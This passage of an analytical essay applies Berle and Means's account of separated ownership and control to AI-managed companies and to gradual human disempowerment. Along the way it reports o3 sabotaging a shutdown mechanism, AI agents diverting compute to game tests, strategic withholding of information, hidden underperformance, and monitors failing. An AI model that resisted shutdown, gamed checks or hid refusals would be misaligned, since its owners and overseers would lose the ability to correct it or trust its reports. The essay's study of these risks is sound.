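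In the discussion below the post, Critch explained how boards reach that point. At first, the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive to correct its course. These check-ins slow the company down, and its rivals have dropped theirs, so the board tells the system to act without check-ins. The system may warn that it will then follow the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the check-ins, but none wants to be the only one that does, and antitrust law makes it harder for them to agree to keep them.

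Means's shareholders signed away their votes because using them was more trouble than it was worth to any one owner. In Critch's story, by contrast, even a sole owner would feel the pressure, because supervision makes the company lose business. Concentrating the shares in fewer hands would therefore not remove this pressure.

Later work supports parts of the mechanism. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that each handover to AI agents can look reasonable and stay well controlled while people's overall influence declines. It adds that markets do little to correct this, because businesses hardly treat lost dignity or agency as a risk. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* models funders who would give up profit to build safe AI of roughly human ability or beyond. In that model, the funders can't minimise the harm from unrestricted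 products that profit-seeking rivals release, so controlling their own firm may not be enough to limit that harm.

### Would an aligned system serve its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that Critch's story implicitly assumed misaligned AI. If the automated executives served their shareholders, he argued, they would not pursue production that brought shareholders nothing, because each system could recognize and choose a much better option for its principals. Christiano considered a system that keeps the board content while drifting away from what the board wants to be a clear case of misalignment.

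Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A system that does what its owners want 99.99 per cent of the time will almost certainly fail them at least once in a million decisions. Each board accepts a small loss of alignment in return for speed, and the losses add up. Christiano agreed that alignment comes in degrees but still thought the danger in the story came from how misaligned the systems had become. Critch's arithmetic shows that some errors are nearly certain, but not that they build on one another, which also depends on whether anyone notices and corrects them.

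Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much serving people would hold a firm back. Critch feared that organisations with simple aims, such as expansion, would cooperate more easily and crowd out those with complicated human aims. Christiano answered that rival firms would have no reason to share their discoveries or charge each other low prices. He also thought that looking after people would take so little of a rich economy's output that firms which did so would hardly fall behind.

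Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued that states would step in. Governments regulate companies and invade small countries over threats much smaller than extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. Leaders would learn of a coming catastrophe if their AI advisers were aligned enough not to lie about it, and only a few powerful governments would need to agree to act. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. Shulman accepted that America and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

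Shulman and Christiano seem to me to have the better of the argument about extinction, provided that the AI systems are honest.

Their case is weaker on control, because an aligned system could pay every dividend and still make all the decisions. The owners would then have control only if they could take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar test, under which people who delegate for a time are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. A board that dropped its check-ins but could resume them would still have control in this sense. Critch's boards lose that ability too, once everyone depends on the production web.

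Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, questioned whether companies even now aim to benefit their shareholders, rather than to raise the value of their shares. A company can raise that value by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, trapping a shareholder who is also a customer, or ruining a competitor whose shares the same person owns. Hart and Zingales had made a related point about pollution. An AI executive that maximised the share price perfectly could therefore leave the company's owners worse off. Similarly, the management scholar Jerry Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, fears "algorithmic corporations" that exploit workers and manipulate prices because they put shareholder value first.

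### From less influence to less income

Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of control as part of a wider decline they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that the economy serves people fairly well today because it needs them as workers and customers. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose to firms that let AI choose investments and suppliers. AI labour is also easier to copy than human labour and faces less regulation, and people who expect machines to replace them have less reason to train.

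The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps from capital they own or government payments, but direct less and less of the economy. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AIs outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop supplying what people need.

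The paper discusses capital ownership only briefly, citing Millidge for the point that it won't preserve power. But much of the difference between the two outcomes depends on who owns capital. People who received most of the profits of an AI economy could outbid AIs for land and food, whoever ran the firms. They would become poor only if they lost their shares or stopped receiving income from them.

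Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, had already described how the income might stop. Firms grow largely out of retained earnings, what remains after wages, dividends, interest, depreciation and taxes. Competition therefore favours firms that pay out less, and Pueyo expected "firms with no effective ownership" to outcompete those that pay households. Suppose two firms start at the same size and each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One pays out half its earnings and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other keeps everything and grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, the second is about four times as large as the first.

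That is a big gap, but the second firm's shareholders lose nothing if they can still claim what the firm has saved. Christiano's reply to Critch also applies here. He argued that in a rich enough economy, people could live well on a small part of their profits and reinvest the rest. He estimated that someone who reinvested 95 per cent, when the average was 99, would lose about half of their share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the rate of reinvestment, the loss is nearer a third. Pueyo's argument is strongest for firms that never had human owners, or whose owners can no longer make them pay out profits.

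Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would make up the difference. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens less, as some oil states already do, so people who relied on it for income would have little influence over it. This also weakens Shulman's hope that states would intervene. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated a government in which people keep their votes while AI systems take over the decisions. In the simulation, people lost the ability to regain control within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. These figures reflect the simulation's assumptions and are not forecasts.

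### A model of owners who can't enforce their wishes

A recent economic model gives a more precise account of an owner with formal authority and little else. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, supposes that a firm's owner knows what its AI agent wants but can't enforce how the agent uses computing capacity. The agent has capacity A and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing the intended work. It chooses b to maximise

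m × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, and m is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it added to the score.

Price changes limit diversion to some extent. When AI agents across the economy divert more, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. But diversion also makes the economy-wide loss more likely. If that loss has a 10 per cent chance and would destroy half of output, m is 0.95, so the agent counts a dollar of profit as 95 cents but still counts its score at full value. Diversion can therefore encourage more diversion, and the same economy may settle at a low or high level of diversion.

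Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers led to a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because the values were guesses. The result also depends on the agent caring about profit to begin with, and wages would provide less restraint as firms employed fewer people.

Some proposals nonetheless rely on shareholding to spread influence over AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that companies developing very capable AI should encourage people around the world to buy their shares. Wide shareholding would spread the profits, but it also left AT&T's owners unable to act together, so Bostrom's plan includes stronger corporate governance and government rules. Laws requiring a human in charge might not help much by themselves. Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be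 founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, expects that companies could comply with "a human frontman signing the paperwork" while AIs made every decision.

### Who draws the comparison with Berle and Means

Explicit comparisons with Berle and Means's 1932 book are hard to find in writing on AI. Millidge, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues all make arguments that resemble the book's, but none of them mentions Berle and Means. Millidge reasons from the decline of the aristocracy and from principal-agent problems in general. Pueyo draws on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whose account of corporate managers owed much to Berle and Means. Pinter takes the distinction between formal and real authority from a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

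Legal scholars have come closest to applying Berle and Means to AI-run firms. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) uses the phrase "separation of ownership and control" for automated firms, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Millidge. In its scenario, owners write detailed instructions into a company's charter or contracts, and a machine carries them out. The machine has little discretion to abuse, so managers' duties of loyalty and care matter less, and less law is needed to make the separation workable. This is plausible for a machine that follows fixed rules, but an AI chief executive that chose its own strategy would have at least as much discretion as the managers Berle and Means described.

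## Would the checks on human managers work on AI managers?

An AI chief executive could run a company that a million people own through index funds or one that its founder owns outright. Berle and Means's argument was mainly about scattered shareholders. The effect of scattered shareholding on owners is therefore separate from the effect AI management would have on them.

### Four combinations of owner and manager

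| Cause of lost control | Scattered owners, human managers | Scattered owners, AI managers | Sole owner, human managers | Sole owner, AI managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner gains too little from acting | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Managers collect the owners' proxies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Managers know more than owners | Yes | Yes, probably by more | Yes | Yes, probably by more |
| Managers' aims differ from owners' | Often | Depends on training | Often | Depends on training |
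| Supervision slows the company down | A little | Perhaps a lot | A little | Perhaps a lot |

The first two causes are the core of the 1932 argument, and AI changes neither much. AT&T's small shareholders would have found it as hard to organise against an AI president as against Theodore Vail. Both causes disappear when one person owns the whole company, since a sole owner can appoint a new board without seeking proxies.

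The other three apply regardless of the number of owners. A sole owner with human managers can usually contain them. The owner may lose money to an idle executive, but can hire someone else who knows the business to investigate. If AIs ran the company, there might be nobody who understood it well enough to investigate, or rivals might have stopped investigating and grown faster, as in Critch's story about boards.

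*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly than Means did, as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Scattered shareholders lack this kind of control because they can't come together to choose a goal. Someone who bought all the shares in an AI-run company could choose any goal and would have the legal power to intervene, but might still be unable to tell what the company was doing, or might find out too late.

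### Votes, boards and takeovers

Shareholders can vote to replace the board, and the new directors can dismiss executives regardless of what the executives want, so in principle this check works on AI managers too. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware law, which governs many of the largest American companies, also requires directors to be human.

But human directors need some information from sources other than the managers they supervise. Fama and Jensen thought organisations worked best when different people proposed and approved decisions. If an AI system writes the company's plans and copies of it brief the directors who approve them, that separation is mostly formal.

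AI could weaken boards even while the chief executive is human. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who looks for deals and can correctly assess half of them alone. The rest need the board's advice, but asking for it suggests a lack of ability and makes dismissal more likely. Shareholders therefore do best with a fairly friendly board, which sometimes keeps a chief executive when a better one is available. If the chief executive can privately consult an AI system that correctly assesses 40 per cent of the remaining deals, the share that needs the board's advice falls from 50 to 30 per cent, and the directors hear less about the business.

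To get the information flowing again, shareholders choose a still friendlier board. Chief executives lose their jobs less often but get lower pay, which leaves them no better off, and the company is worth less. AI that improves the chief executive's own judgement raises the company's value, but it also leads to friendlier boards. Giving directors AI as well offsets only part of the effect, unless it improves their skills considerably more than the chief executive's. This result is theoretical, and Ferreira and Li assume that controlling shareholders choose the board themselves. Scattered shareholders might not manage even to choose a friendlier board.

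A takeover requires a share price that reflects bad management and a buyer who expects to do better, whether the manager is a human or an AI. But the threat of a takeover disciplines human managers because they fear for their jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers made less effort once state laws made hostile bids harder. An AI manager might behave the same way before and after such a law.

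Suppose a buyer acquires every share of a failing AI-run company and installs a different AI system. This removes the proxy problem, but the buyer still has to judge whether the new system is better than the old one. If both systems are built on the same model, they may share the same faults. Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copying one agent within and between firms makes mistakes more correlated than they are among people. However, the buyer can run both systems on the same set of past decisions and compare the results, which is impossible with two human candidates. The buyer regains the power to choose the management, but whether that amounts to directing the business depends on how well such tests predict what the system will do once it is in charge.

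### Pay in stock

Stock motivates managers who want to be rich, but AI systems pursue whatever their training and instructions have led them to pursue, which may not include money. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money".

Berle and Means worried that managers with few shares gain the most by taking money out of the company. An AI system with no use for private wealth has no such incentive, even if it owns no shares. A developer could train the system to care about its own money so that stock would motivate it, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that the stock was meant to remove. Bonuses also don't help when an AI system fails because it has met a situation unlike anything in its training.

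In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview, Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize argues for paying AIs anyway. Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals should earn wages and own things such as land and shares. They would then depend on secure property themselves, so they would hesitate to seize what people own. Similarly, the other 49 states could vote to divide up Alaska's roughly trillion dollars of property, but they don't, partly because each would fear being next.

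The host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans could fight back and are much like other Americans. People in an AI economy might produce nothing, and AIs could cut them out without threatening one another. Assadi replied that every AI will expect newer ones to make it obsolete, and so won't want a rule that the unproductive lose their property. That reply is weaker if developers can keep upgrading the older systems. Even if it is right, it shows that people would keep their property but does little to show that they would control it. In Assadi's scenario, AIs could refuse work, and people would live on their investments, much as Berle and Means's shareholders already did.

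### Disclosure and legal duties

Audits and company reports depend on an outsider being able to understand, given enough time, what managers did. An AI system can record far more of its activity than an executive would write down, but people may not be able to read the record as fast as the system produces it. They may also lack the skill to understand it, since companies use AI systems partly because the systems outperform people. Other AI systems could check the record fast enough. *Governing AI Agents* calls this promising but warns that the monitors have the same weaknesses as the systems they watch, and that a monitor's failure does more damage the more people rely on it.

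The law of agency requires an agent to tell the principal about important facts that the agent knows or should know. Applying this rule to an AI system requires establishing what the system knows, which is an open scientific question. The law also forbids an agent to profit secretly from the principal's business or to help a competitor. An AI manager with no interest in profit might still break this rule, because its developer has commercial interests and may supply the same system to the principal's competitors.

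Courts enforce such duties mainly with damages, and the state can add fines or prison in serious cases. These penalties don't deter an AI system that values neither money nor freedom, though they can still deter directors, developers and owners. But as Hadfield and Koh note, the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an AI system with an instruction as general as "make $1 million" may do many things that nobody foresaw.

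### Dismissal

The threat of dismissal encourages human managers to work well, and dismissal removes those who don't. The threat wouldn't motivate an AI system that is indifferent to being replaced, but owners could still remove it. Removal should in some ways be easier than with a human manager, since software has no severance contract or friends on the board. But a company that has let its experienced staff go may be unable to operate while it changes systems, so its owners may keep a poor one.

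The system might also resist removal. *How to Count AIs* cites a 2025 finding by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. The model resisted less when researchers asked it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". These were artificial tests of a model that is now old, but they are still a reason not to make AIs fear dismissal as people do. A system that valued its own survival would have more reason to prevent its removal.

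### Whether AI could strengthen owners

Owners delegate to managers because they can't write instructions for every situation. A purchasing manager told to pay a fixed price for raw materials would miss a fall in the market. One told to buy from the cheapest supplier might choose a firm on bad terms with its workers. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* argues that delegation becomes less valuable as more decisions become computable, because owners could then instruct a machine directly instead of relying on a manager's discretion. The article's example is an automated newsletter that collects stories, emails them to subscribers and takes payment. It accepts that no company has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because no one can foresee every change. The argument is therefore much stronger for a simple business like the newsletter than for a large company like AT&T.

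AI may also help a head office control its branches. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather the local knowledge that good decisions depend on. If only a café's manager knows what the neighbourhood likes, it is more efficient for the manager to own the ovens. But AI can extract much of this knowledge from sales records and other data, and process more of it than anyone at head office could.

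Once such knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to be more efficient in their model if

λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the factor by which joint direction of the branches multiplies the value of a local manager's extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value the manager could achieve without head office. If managers could achieve a third of it alone, central ownership would be sure to win when joint direction more than doubled the value of their effort.

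In this model, headquarters gains control. A founder who owned the whole company and ran its head office would have more control over the branches. For scattered shareholders, the only change would be that the executives they already couldn't control had become more powerful.

Both arguments also assume that AI does what the people at the top intend. Hadfield and Koh compare setting an AI system's training objective to writing a contract. Neither covers every contingency, so a system can be very good at optimising for something its designers didn't want. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also began suggesting a hired assassin as the answer to a user's marital troubles. But they also note that, while most people dislike work, developers might be able to design AI systems that don't shirk, which would make much monitoring unnecessary.

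Owners might still get poor work without knowing it. *Governing AI Agents* notes that AI agents can already deceive people, including by strategically withholding information. Suppose an AI manager had ethical objections to some of its tasks and did them badly without saying so. Some owners might welcome an executive with scruples, but they can overrule a refusal or replace the system in response only if they know about the refusal. To look for hidden refusals, an owner could give the system similar work described in two different ways and compare the results, which would be far easier to do with an AI manager than with a human one.

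### Who controls today's AI companies

Investors in several leading AI companies have already accepted limited control, although in these cases control stays with people rather than AI managers. Means would probably have classed these arrangements as legal devices. Anthropic's announcement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. As a last resort, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

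When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26 per cent of the business but kept the right to appoint and remove all the directors. The business's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Meta uses a simpler device, Class B shares with ten votes each, which give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes with a much smaller part of the stock.

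Such rights can be weaker than they look. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't keep him out, because the company depended on people who took his side. Owners could similarly come to depend on an AI system that did most of the company's work, whether or not it resisted them. Companies can also drop these arrangements. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests, but had given up that status by May 2024.

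### Proposals for keeping people in control

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing income after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that could do people's jobs. They rank them by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income. Philanthropy ranks lowest, and it fails as soon as the rich change their minds. A universal basic income ranks next. It gives citizens cash, but they can influence companies only by voting for politicians who can tax and regulate them. The usual objection is that a government might stop paying people whose work it no longer needed. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many people who don't work, especially the elderly. But those countries still depend on the work of most other citizens.

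A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on behalf of the state and distributes the dividends. It can vote at company meetings, and still gets its dividends if a company moves abroad. It could hold blocks large enough to elect directors, which would deal with the problem of scattered ownership. However, citizens would control the companies only as far as they controlled the government.

Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves. Trammell and Ho put this higher on their scale, but say an active sovereign fund might in some ways give people more control. The history of AT&T suggests that it would. Small shareholders would get their dividends, but few would have a reason to organise a vote. Governments could instead hand out cash and let people choose whether to buy shares. Many might then save too little, and buyers would have no reason to consider how keeping capital widely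 spread benefits everyone else.

At the top of the scale, citizens own particular pieces of equipment and have switches that let them direct the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. The switches are meant to replace the strike, which let workers stop production when they had no other influence. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish, and that switches for destroying critical infrastructure would be very dangerous if done wrong. The switches also share a problem with strikes, which workers needed unions to overcome. If 100 million citizens each owned one identical machine, a citizen who switched one off would lose all the income from it but cut total output by only a hundred-millionth.

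*How to Count AIs* proposes AI-run companies called algorithmic corporations. In each one, an AI manager holds a digital key that commits the company to contracts and payments. The manager can give other AIs narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100, and anyone dealing with the company can check its credentials against a public register. Owners must be identifiable people, and a sale of the company takes effect only when it is publicly recorded. These requirements would help with the danger, raised in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, that an automated business could lose its ownership records and keep trading with no known owner.

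The scheme makes owners easy to find, mainly so that courts can hold them responsible, but it does less to give them control. *How to Count AIs* predicts that the company's goals will generally come to match those of its senior AI managers, who will share power only with AIs that have the same goals. In response to the problem of gradual disempowerment, the paper says that governments can tax these companies and voters can restrict them, but this relies on political influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. An owner who disliked the managers' goals could also take all the assets out as dividends and wind the company up. This gives a sole owner real power, but a million small shareholders would have to agree before they could use it.
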